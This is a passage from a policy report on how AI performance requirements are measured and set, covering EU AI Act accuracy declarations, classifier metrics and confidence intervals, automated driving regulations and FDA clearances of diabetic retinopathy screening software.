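A standard can include a measurement requirement, which fixes the metric, test data, procedure and report format but lets a buyer or regulator decide whether the declared result is good enough. This suits a committee whose members know how to count a system's errors but can't agree on how many to allow. The declared figures help a buyer only if providers have measured the same thing in the same way.

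### Accuracy in Article 15

The AI Act takes roughly this approach to accuracy. Article 15(1) sets a very loose performance requirement that high-risk systems achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(3) sets a measurement requirement that providers declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74, part of the Act's preamble, adds that providers should present this information clearly and without misleading statements.

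In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission defined accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The statistical measure also called accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is only one possible metric.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or court rulings that clarify what level is appropriate. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the researchers were unsure whether anyone was developing them.

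### Standards and guidance on measurement

The X-ray software is a classifier, a system that sorts items into categories. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213, defines the common metrics for classifiers by formula and describes an assessment in five steps: the evaluator identifies the task, specifies the metrics, runs the evaluation, collects the system's outputs and generates the results. Other clauses cover test data, statistical tests and reporting.

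The introduction to TS 4213 gives the example of a new model with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the best existing model. On 500 test images, that would be 489 correct answers against 481. Whether this difference is meaningful depends on how the developer chose the test set and on the role of chance. TS 4213 covers both, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for classifiers.

TS 4213 is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, became a registered draft on 29 May 2026. Luxembourg's standards portal still listed it as under development in July (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026)), so the 2022 edition remained current.

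CEN's draft standard prEN 18281, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*, defines about 40 metrics and matches them to tasks. National bodies began commenting on it on 19 March 2026, and publication is planned for 3 March 2027.

The draft shows how much detail has to be specified for results to be comparable. X-ray software might draw a box around a collapsed lung, and an evaluator has to decide whether it is in the right place. The evaluator usually divides the area where the software's box and the radiologist's box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box covers 100 square centimetres and they share 60, the result is 60/140, or 43%. That counts as a miss under the typical cut-off of 50% but as a success under a cut-off of 40%. The draft requires every computation to be fully reproducible and, for some metrics, requires evaluators to state the settings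 they chose.

Europe's general standard on accuracy is much less advanced. The committee first assigned accuracy and robustness to prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to a draft on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists the transparency draft under its old title, which could mislead a provider. Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5, and DIN dates the start of its projects on them to 4 August 2026, less than seven months before the Commission's request expires. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to set a pass threshold for X-ray software.

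Guidance for language models follows a similar pattern. NIST published an initial draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and took comments until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton responded that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective, and urged NIST to add reliability.

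A companion report, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in benchmark scores. A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, so a model's score on them can differ from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty often gives a more precise estimate of the uncertainty.

In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also published best practices for running evaluations. The network left the interpretation of results out of scope, so readers must decide what counts as a good score.

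### What 92% means for a hospital

Suppose a provider tests its software on 100 urgent chest X-rays and the software flags 92 of them. Its sensitivity is 92%, but another 100 urgent images would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.92 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 85% to 96%. With 920 of 1,000 urgent images, it would run from about 90% to 94%.

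A competitor that flags 88 of its own 100 urgent images has an interval from about 80% to 93%. The two intervals overlap a lot, so a hospital can't tell from these declarations which product is better. It would help if both companies used the same 1,000 urgent images, because an evaluator could then look only at the images on which the products disagreed. One product might catch 60 that the other missed, and miss 20 that the other caught. Two equally good products would almost never split 60 to 20 by chance. TS 4213 includes the McNemar test for such paired results.

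Sensitivity covers only the urgent images. Specificity is the share of the other images that the software correctly does not flag. If specificity is 90%, the number of false alarms depends heavily on how many of a hospital's X-rays are urgent. The table compares two hospitals that use the same software on 10,000 X-rays each.

| | 10% of X-rays are urgent | 1% of X-rays are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent X-rays | 1,000 | 100 |
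| Urgent X-rays flagged | 920 | 92 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 51% | about 8.5% |
| Statistical accuracy of the software | about 90% | about 90% |
| Statistical accuracy of never flagging anything | 90% | 99% |

About half the alerts are correct in the first hospital, but only about one in twelve is correct in the second, where radiologists may start to ignore them. Software that never raised an alert would be useless in both hospitals, yet its statistical accuracy in the second would be 99%, compared with 90% for the real product.

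A provider should therefore declare sensitivity and specificity separately, so that each hospital can work out the share of correct alerts from its own proportion of urgent cases. The result is approximate because sensitivity can also differ between hospitals, for example if one sees more small collapses, which are harder to spot.

### Four choices behind one figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use skin cancer detection to identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough. Each involves judging which errors matter, even when a developer treats the choice as technical.

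The choice of metric affects how much each type of error counts. For example, statistical accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, even though a missed cancer can be fatal.

A provider then has to balance its metrics. Many providers combine them in a single score such as F1, which merges sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. The same X-ray software would have an F1 of about 0.65 in the first hospital and 0.16 in the second. Another method is to count each missed case as, say, ten false alarms. That assumes someone can weigh a patient's death against a radiologist's time, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note is ethically controversial. Reporting each metric separately makes the results easier to check, but whoever later sets a minimum for each metric still has to decide which matters more.

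The third choice is the test data, which should represent the patients and equipment the system will be used with. An overall figure can hide a serious weakness. If 90 of the 100 urgent X-rays came from fixed scanners and 10 from portable ones, the software could reach 92% by flagging 88 of the fixed-scanner X-rays and only 4 of the portable ones. That would matter to a hospital that X-rays its sickest patients at the bedside with a portable scanner. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for specific groups of people but not for types of scanner, so a standard would have to add that requirement.

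Finally, someone has to choose an acceptance threshold. A developer could compare its system with the average doctor or with the best one. A system that replaces a specialist's check-up may need to perform better than one that only supplements a visit to a general practitioner.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across all high-risk uses. For a single use, though, a committee could make all four choices once, for all providers, or make only the first three and let buyers set the threshold.

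A general standard can't fix how performance is measured, even if it leaves the threshold open. It can offer a range of metrics and require each provider to justify its choice, but one company may then declare sensitivity and another an F1 score. Both would conform, and a hospital couldn't compare their figures. Specifying a useful measurement therefore takes some of the same sector knowledge as setting a threshold.

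### Robustness of what, and to what?

Robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, is harder to declare. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word means little until a provider specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes.

Two studies of medical imaging software tested different kinds of robustness. One trained software to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then also tested it on American X-rays to examine its robustness to a change of population. The other tested software that looked for kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small, deliberate changes to an image meant to cause an error. Software could do well on either test and badly on the other.

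Both studies measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The choice of metric also matters, because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked. If a new scanner lowered the score of every X-ray by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but fewer urgent images would reach the score that triggers an alert, so sensitivity would fall. A provider could truthfully declare the software's AUROC robust to the new scanner even though the software missed more collapsed lungs.

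Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered scheme much like Bisconti and Galisai's, but they emphasize the choice of test more than the threshold. They also want a repository of recommended tests that standards bodies could update faster than the standards themselves.

### What a declaration has to contain

For two declarations to be comparable, both would need roughly the following information. The examples are illustrations.

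| What the provider states | Example for the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| The version and settings tested | Version 3.1, at the alert setting used in hospitals |
| The task | Flagging collapsed lungs in adults, before a radiologist reads the image |
| Results as counts, with intervals | 92 of 100 urgent images flagged (85% to 96%); 90 false alarms among 900 other images (8% to 12%) |
| The source of the test data | Five hospitals that supplied no training data, one image per patient |
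| The source of the correct answers | The majority verdict of three radiologists |
| Results for subgroups | Separate counts by sex, age group and type of scanner |
| Results under changed conditions | Both error rates on a scanner model absent from the training data |
| Who ran the test, and when | The name of the laboratory and the date |

The alert setting is easy to overlook. Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses how high the score must be to raise an alert. Lowering this cut-off catches more urgent cases but causes more false alarms. A company could therefore test its software with a low cut-off and sell it with a higher one.

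Even with all this information, a provider with easy test images would look better than one with hard images. A common test set solves this problem if developers can't train on it. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) describes a similar new programme at NIST, which tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with large models that process both images and text. Such a programme still needs no pass threshold, but the provider no longer assesses its own model.

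### Who reads the declaration?

Declaring a system's measured performance exposes a poor system only if someone who can refuse the system reads the declaration. Energy labels on appliances offer some evidence of what happens when buyers read such declarations. Manufacturers measure energy consumption by a set method and declare the result, and customers choose which appliance to buy.

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied air conditioners and water heaters sold in the United States. The efficiency of the models on offer responded more strongly to energy prices after labels became compulsory. This suggests that labels helped buyers act on an existing concern about energy costs, though other things also changed over the period.

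*Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2016) identifies a weakness in the American label, which gives a yearly running cost based on national averages even though electricity prices and usage vary widely between states. In an online experiment, participants who saw costs for their own state made better choices. They spent about the same on efficiency overall, but the spending shifted toward states with high prices and heavy use. The purchases were hypothetical, so real shoppers may respond less. The label's problem closely resembles that of the two hospitals, which need different figures to judge the same X-ray software.

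Labels also need enforcement. The European Commission has estimated that 10% to 25% of products on the market don't fully comply with the EU's efficiency and labelling rules, and that this loses about a tenth of the expected energy savings. The EU also bans the least efficient appliances under separate ecodesign rules, so even customers who ignore the labels can't buy them.

Declaring measured performance without a pass threshold is most useful where the buyer suffers from a poor product. Someone who buys an inefficient fridge pays the electricity bill. A hospital suffers part of the harm from bad X-ray software, through wasted work and perhaps lawsuits, and it employs people who can interpret a sensitivity figure. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants may never notice the good candidates it wrongly rejects. Those applicants suffer much of the harm, but they don't receive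 the instructions for use and can't choose a different product. A declaration does little here unless a regulator reads it and is prepared to act.

### When a declared figure becomes binding

A buyer can turn a declared figure into a pass threshold. A hospital might accept bids only for software with a declared sensitivity of at least 90%, or write the declared value into the contract and demand a refund if the software falls short. Governments have done this with energy labels. A 2012 EU directive required central governments to buy appliances in the highest available efficiency class, subject to conditions such as cost and sufficient competition. If enough buyers did this, they could set a minimum for the whole market without any change to the standard.

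Regulators can also treat a manufacturer's own declared value as a limit for that model. Under the EU's appliance rules, an authority typically tests one unit. If the unit uses more energy than declared, beyond a tolerance that is often 10%, the authority tests three more, and the model fails if their average is also too high.

False declarations can be expensive as well. In 2012, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars. The companies compensated owners and, in 2014, agreed to pay a $100 million penalty.

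Liability is harder to establish for AI. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the manufacturer presented it, including in the instructions. But a patient whose collapsed lung the software missed can't disprove a declared sensitivity of 92% with that case alone, because software with that sensitivity misses 8 in 100 urgent cases.

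The hospital has more data, but perhaps still too little. If the software missed 7 of the hospital's first 50 urgent cases, its observed sensitivity would be 86%. Software with a true sensitivity of 92% would miss 7 or more of 50 about one time in ten. The hospital would need several hundred urgent cases to show convincingly that sensitivity was that far below 92%. It would also have to record the misses, which requires a radiologist to classify every image independently of the software.

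The prospect of liability could also change what providers declare. *Recital 74* calls for the "expected" level of performance, which suggests a best estimate, such as 92%. A cautious provider might prefer to declare 85%, the lower end of its interval, because that figure is safer to promise. If one company declares an estimate and another a guaranteed minimum, the better product may look worse. A standard can prevent this by requiring both figures and specifying which one the provider guarantees.

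## How do automated driving rules set numerical requirements?

Rules for automated driving contain some of the most precise performance requirements for any AI system. For example, a car that steers itself along a motorway must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it if the gap exceeds a distance set by a formula. The rules are part of vehicle law, which in Europe and many other places requires an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. They combine numerical limits with process requirements, and the newest relies mainly on process requirements.

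### Speed, distance and cutting in

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping. The system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver does something else, and it prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. It may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The first version entered into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which made the system useful mainly in traffic jams. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

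Some approved cars are limited to speeds below 130 km/h. The manufacturer has to declare a maximum speed based on how far ahead the sensors can detect objects, because the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Braking from 130 km/h at 6 m/s² takes about 109 metres, plus the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Above 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes by itself to find a safer place to stop if the driver doesn't respond.

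The minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which grows from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, and a bus or heavy lorry at least 40 metres. Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to each country's traffic rules instead.

The rule on cutting in uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a collision if

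time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and another car pulls in ahead at 58 km/h. The closing speed is 20 m/s, so the limit is 1.67 + 0.35, or about 2.0 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 40 metres. The car needs 33 of those metres to slow to the other car's speed at 6 m/s². The other 7 metres allow for a delay of 0.35 seconds before it brakes at full strength.

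The drafters also specified that the gap be measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if that car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the gap is smaller, the system must still try to reduce the harm, but a collision doesn't by itself breach this clause. Different examiners can reproduce the situation on a test track and should reach the same verdict.

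### The competent and careful driver

The regulation requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two models of this driver for three motorway events: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, or the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

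| | First driver model | Second driver model |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver notices a car cutting in | When it strays more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane | When its predicted path conflicts and the gap is too short for comfort |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | No separate allowance |
| Time from that judgement to braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Hard, up to about 7.6 m/s² | In proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |

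The first driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, and at a closing speed of 20 m/s the gap shrinks by 23 metres in that time. The formula's 0.35 seconds is less strict than it looks because it is measured from a later point, when the intruding car is already over the line and has been visibly moving for 0.72 seconds.

The second driver anticipates, and in the example with the two cars would plan to brake gently once the gap fell below roughly 175 metres, reach a deceleration of 4 m/s² at about 120 metres, and use full braking only below about 48 metres. The two models may therefore give different results on whether a given collision was preventable. The regulation offers both as guidance and doesn't rank them.

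Both models describe an attentive driver. Real traffic also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system could be safer than the average driver and still perform worse than the simulated one. The drafters also expected automated systems to prevent some collisions that the simulated driver could not.

### Hazards that the numbers miss

The formula doesn't help if a sensor fails or fog hides the other car. Regulation No. 157 deals with these hazards mainly through process requirements in an annex on functional and operational safety. Functional safety concerns faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error. Operational safety concerns dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when the system fails to recognise an object, sunlight blinds a camera or the driver misuses the system.

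The manufacturer must document how it has dealt with both kinds of hazard and how it will manage safety for as long as the system is in use. The approval authority then audits the manufacturer's safety management, using spot checks and tests to see whether the argument is sound and whether the company follows the processes it describes.

| Hazard | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Driving too close in slow traffic | Minimum distance for each speed |
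| Another vehicle cutting in | Collision avoidance above the calculated time |
| A pedestrian in plain view crossing the car's path at up to 5 km/h | Collision avoidance up to 60 km/h |
| The same pedestrian when the car is going faster | "Strategies to reduce the potential for a collision" |
| Failure of a sensor or control unit | Safety analysis, audit and tests with simulated faults |
| Fog, missed objects, misuse by the driver | Safety analysis, audit and selected tests |

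The audit and the track tests depend on each other. A test track can cover only some combinations of speed, weather and traffic, so the manufacturer has to use the documentation to show that the system also meets the performance requirements in untested conditions. Track tests are still needed because an audit alone could miss a car that brakes too late.

### The EU's limit on deaths

Lane keeping still needs a driver who can take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive without one, such as shuttles in a defined area, lorries on a fixed route between two depots, and cars that park themselves. It has a similar rule on vehicles that cut in, with separate values for vehicles whose passengers stand or wear no seat belts. The table gives the time to collision above which each vehicle must avoid a crash, so a lower figure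 is stricter.

| Closing speed | UN lane keeping | EU driverless vehicle, passengers belted | EU driverless vehicle, passengers standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The last column is so lenient because it is based on braking at only 2.4 m/s², since harder braking could throw standing passengers to the floor. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, a shuttle with standing passengers has to avoid the crash only if it has more than about 60 metres to do so, compared with 27 metres for a vehicle with belted passengers. The formula thus includes a judgement about how to divide risk between people inside and outside the vehicle.

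A manufacturer may replace these values with different parameters if it documents them, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports its assumptions with data from vehicles in service. For situations outside the regulation's list, the manufacturer has to generate its own test scenarios.

The regulation's best-known number is a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. It appears only in a footnote, as an "indicative" criterion that manufacturers could consider, and is derived from accident data on European buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The main text requires each manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, so the regulation sets a process requirement and only suggests a number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing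 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change the footnote.

The footnote also uses a different human baseline, with accident statistics in place of the UN's simulated driver. These statistics include crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so matching them is probably easier than matching a driver who is always careful. But they record real events rather than the behavior of a modeled driver. The EU regulation directs manufacturers to take both kinds of information into account where available.

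### Thirty million hours without a death

Like the railway limits, a limit of one death in 10 million hours is very hard to verify. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. If a fleet has driven T hours without a death, its operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

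To bring 3/T down to 10⁻⁷, the fleet must drive for 30 million hours. A thousand vehicles each driving ten hours a day would take 3,000 days, or a little over eight years. At an average of 40 km/h, they would drive 1.2 billion kilometres. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 13 years.

Even a good system could easily fail this test. A system that exactly met the limit would cause an average of three deaths in 30 million hours and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A system twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of causing none.

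EU law made the evidence harder to collect by limiting most driverless vehicle types to 1,500 new registrations a year. A manufacturer that registered vehicles steadily at that limit, and ran each for ten hours a day, would need more than three years to reach 30 million hours. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. Together they could drive that many hours in about a year, but they belong to several companies and use different software. Each company also updates its software often, and an old version's record may be weak evidence about a new one.

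An authority therefore can't wait for direct proof before it approves a vehicle. The EU regulation instead requires an overall safety target backed by validation results, and evidence that the system doesn't increase risk compared with a human driver in each relevant traffic scenario. The manufacturer can use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, as long as it shows that the simulator agrees with physical tests. It must then monitor the vehicles in service. A death rate is more useful at that stage, because showing that a system is dangerous can take far less driving than showing that it is safe. Three deaths in the first million hours would be overwhelming evidence that a system doesn't meet the limit.

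Less severe harms are easier to count. If a type of injury had a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the limit for deaths, the same thousand vehicles would need only 30 days without such an injury. But deaths may have different causes from injuries, just as AI catastrophes may have different causes from minor AI failures.

### A stricter rule for parking

When the task is very narrow, a regulator can require a vehicle to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path in the direction of driving. The March 2026 amendment set this requirement for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space. The requirement replaced the calculated collision times, and in return the amendment lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations.

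In a car park, the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, a limit that would be impractical on a motorway, and the manufacturer must choose a lower speed if the space is narrow. Braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about 6 metres, plus the distance it travels before it brakes. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, which include placing an object behind a curve or at the end of a ramp. The object is the size of the smallest person the system can detect. However, the manufacturer specifies that size, so an auditor would need to check that it is no larger than a small child.

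### The UN's general regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation on automated driving systems, from cars that need a driver on standby to robotaxis. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the relevant treaty on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, although news reports described it as already adopted. As of early December it was not in force. A parallel text under a second treaty covers countries such as the United States and China, which must each decide how far to bring it into national law.

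The safety goal of the new global rules sounds much like that of Regulation No. 157. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must match or exceed a competent human driver. But the way a manufacturer shows this has changed. The co-chair of the drafting group told a March meeting that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft has no single "bright-line performance metric".

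Manufacturers still have to test their systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text calls for simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer includes the results in the safety case and argues that they are good enough, and the authority judges that argument.

The definition of a competent and careful driver has become much vaguer. In Regulation No. 157, this driver has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. A proposed change to the draft guidance for the new regulation, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. A British proposal of May 2026 mentions the options of comparing the system with a reference driver or assessing its behaviour. One company could then build a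 simulated driver with fixed reaction times while another listed what a careful driver does, and an authority would have trouble comparing the two.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, leaves more to the developer than the UN regulation, which at least sets a loose benchmark of a careful human driver. UL 4600 requires a developer to build a safety case, have an independent assessor examine it and track indicators that would show if the argument no longer held. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no maximum crash rate, and the developer must justify what risk is acceptable. Two robotaxi companies could therefore conform with very different crash rates, just as the two providers of X-ray software could conform with different risk criteria.

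### Why the numbers ran out

Motorway lane keeping suited numerical requirements unusually well. Motorways exclude most of the people and movements that make driving unpredictable, and a few events account for much of the remaining danger. Whether a car can stop in time depends largely on speed, distance and braking, which engineers can measure. People had also been driving on motorways for decades, so the drafters could base their limits on human reactions rather than decide from scratch how much risk was acceptable. Collisions are also easy to recognise, whereas people might disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is misleading.

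City driving weakens most of these advantages. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down before any child appears, which depends more on expecting the child than on braking quickly. Regulation No. 157 already requires "anticipatory behaviour" but sets no numerical requirement for it. A regulation for every kind of road and vehicle would need a huge list of scenarios and would still miss some. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, describes the new UN regulation as "use-case agnostic". This makes shared numerical limits hard to write, for the same reason as in horizontal AI standards.

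The drafters also needed a text that would work under two treaties, both in countries where an authority approves vehicles and in those, like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. That may have been a motive, but it seems a weaker explanation, because American manufacturers have long certified their cars against numerical crash tests.

Generality doesn't fully explain the change either. The EU's 2022 regulation applies in towns and still sets numerical requirements for some common dangers. A driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The UN could have required a minimum set of such tests alongside the safety case. The tests would have kept some clearly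 inadequate vehicles off the road, even though passing them would not have shown that a vehicle was safe everywhere.

Some countries may add their own numbers. At the January meeting that approved the drafts, China's representative said its national rules would build on the UN text with "additional and more detailed provisions". The European Commission's proposals for a second phase, dated October 2026, concentrate on process, including a recovery plan in case a whole fleet fails at once. A faulty update can reach thousands of cars overnight, a danger that a collision test on one car would not reveal.

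## How do medical device rules set numerical requirements for AI?

American regulations for diagnostic AI rarely set a pass threshold, but a company usually has to meet one anyway. The company either agrees on performance goals with the regulator before its clinical trial or has to match the performance of a product already on the market.

### From a general duty to a list of controls

US law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. The FDA applies this requirement by sorting devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as eye charts, need only meet general rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Each class III device, such as a pacemaker, needs full approval based on its own evidence. For class II, the FDA writes "special controls", which are rules for one type of device.

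A device with no predecessor starts in class III, however low its risk. Its maker can ask for a "De Novo" classification, in which the FDA moves the device to a lower class. If that is class II, the FDA also writes the special controls for the new type. Makers of later devices can take a shorter route, called 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market.

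The FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo route in April 2018. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to blood vessels that can cause blindness. It tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

The special controls for this device type in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity process and training for the people who take the photographs. The maker must evaluate sensitivity and specificity in clinical tests, calculate confidence intervals and print the results in the labelling. The controls set process and measurement requirements but no minimum score. Software that detected only 60% of cases could satisfy the wording of every control, though it would probably fail the FDA's review.

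### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye were trained for four hours, then took pictures of the participants' eyes for the software to assess. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the end.

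The researchers could analyse data from 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives 95% confidence intervals of 81.9% to 92.9% for sensitivity and 86.9% to 93.1% for specificity.

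The summary describes the performance thresholds as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the formal statistical test only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were the values the researchers assumed when planning the trial. The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters for sensitivity. The first and third rows are approximate because they use the Wilson interval.

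| Reading of the sensitivity goal | Cases the software had to detect, out of 198 | Result with 173 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval above 75% | 161 | Pass |
| Observed score of at least 85% | 169 | Pass |
| Lower end of the interval above 85% | 179 | Fail |

Forty participants had no completed grading from the specialist centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%). The interval still excludes 75%, but the observed score is below 85%. The software also returned no result for 33 people because their images were poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Under the labelling, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so the software did not necessarily miss those 10 cases.

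The FDA had advised on the trial's endpoints, statistics and design. According to its summary, the thresholds reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients the company expected to enrol. They therefore depended partly on what a trial of practical size could show, not only on a judgement about how many missed cases patients should accept. The FDA argued that the misses were acceptable because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat screening gives another chance to find it. Existing practice also missed many cases, with earlier studies finding average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists examining eyes directly.

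### What later devices had to show

Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight FDA decisions on this type of device up to July 2026. All seven after the first used the 510(k) route. EyeArt became the first competitor to IDx-DR in 2020. According to Innolitics' *EyeArt*, the product's maker had designed the trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. The FDA then compared EyeArt with IDx-DR.

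AEYE-DS, cleared in 2022, had stricter goals than IDx-DR. The lower end of its interval had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. These thresholds nearly match the lower ends of IDx-DR's intervals, 81.9% and 86.9%. The summary doesn't explain why they were chosen, but the match suggests that IDx-DR's results became the minimum for AEYE-DS.

With one image per eye, AEYE-DS detected 53 of 57 cases, a sensitivity of 93% (confidence interval 83.3% to 97.2%). Missing one more patient would have lowered the bottom of the interval to about 81%, and the trial would have failed. Specificity also met its goal. With two images per eye, however, the lower end of the interval for specificity was 85.2%, below the goal of 87%. The company argued that this would only send more healthy people for an eye examination, and the FDA cleared both modes. The company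 could therefore explain missing a performance goal, which it could not have done with a pass threshold in a regulation.

In 2024 AEYE-DS gained clearance for use with a handheld camera, with the company's own 2022 product as the predicate. In the second of two studies, the lower ends of the confidence intervals were 80% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity, according to the FDA's summary (2024). Both would have missed the 2022 goals of 82% and 87%. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, nevertheless describe the results as exceeding those goals in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. They compare the goals with the observed scores rather than the lower ends of the intervals.

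Another handheld product, a successor to IDx-DR, may show where the limit lies. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it in 2023, again with FDA input on the endpoints (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024). Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put its sensitivity at 81% and its specificity at 82%. It is not among the eight decisions, but the list doesn't show whether the FDA rejected it or the company never applied.

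### Stroke alerts, flu tests and the source of a number

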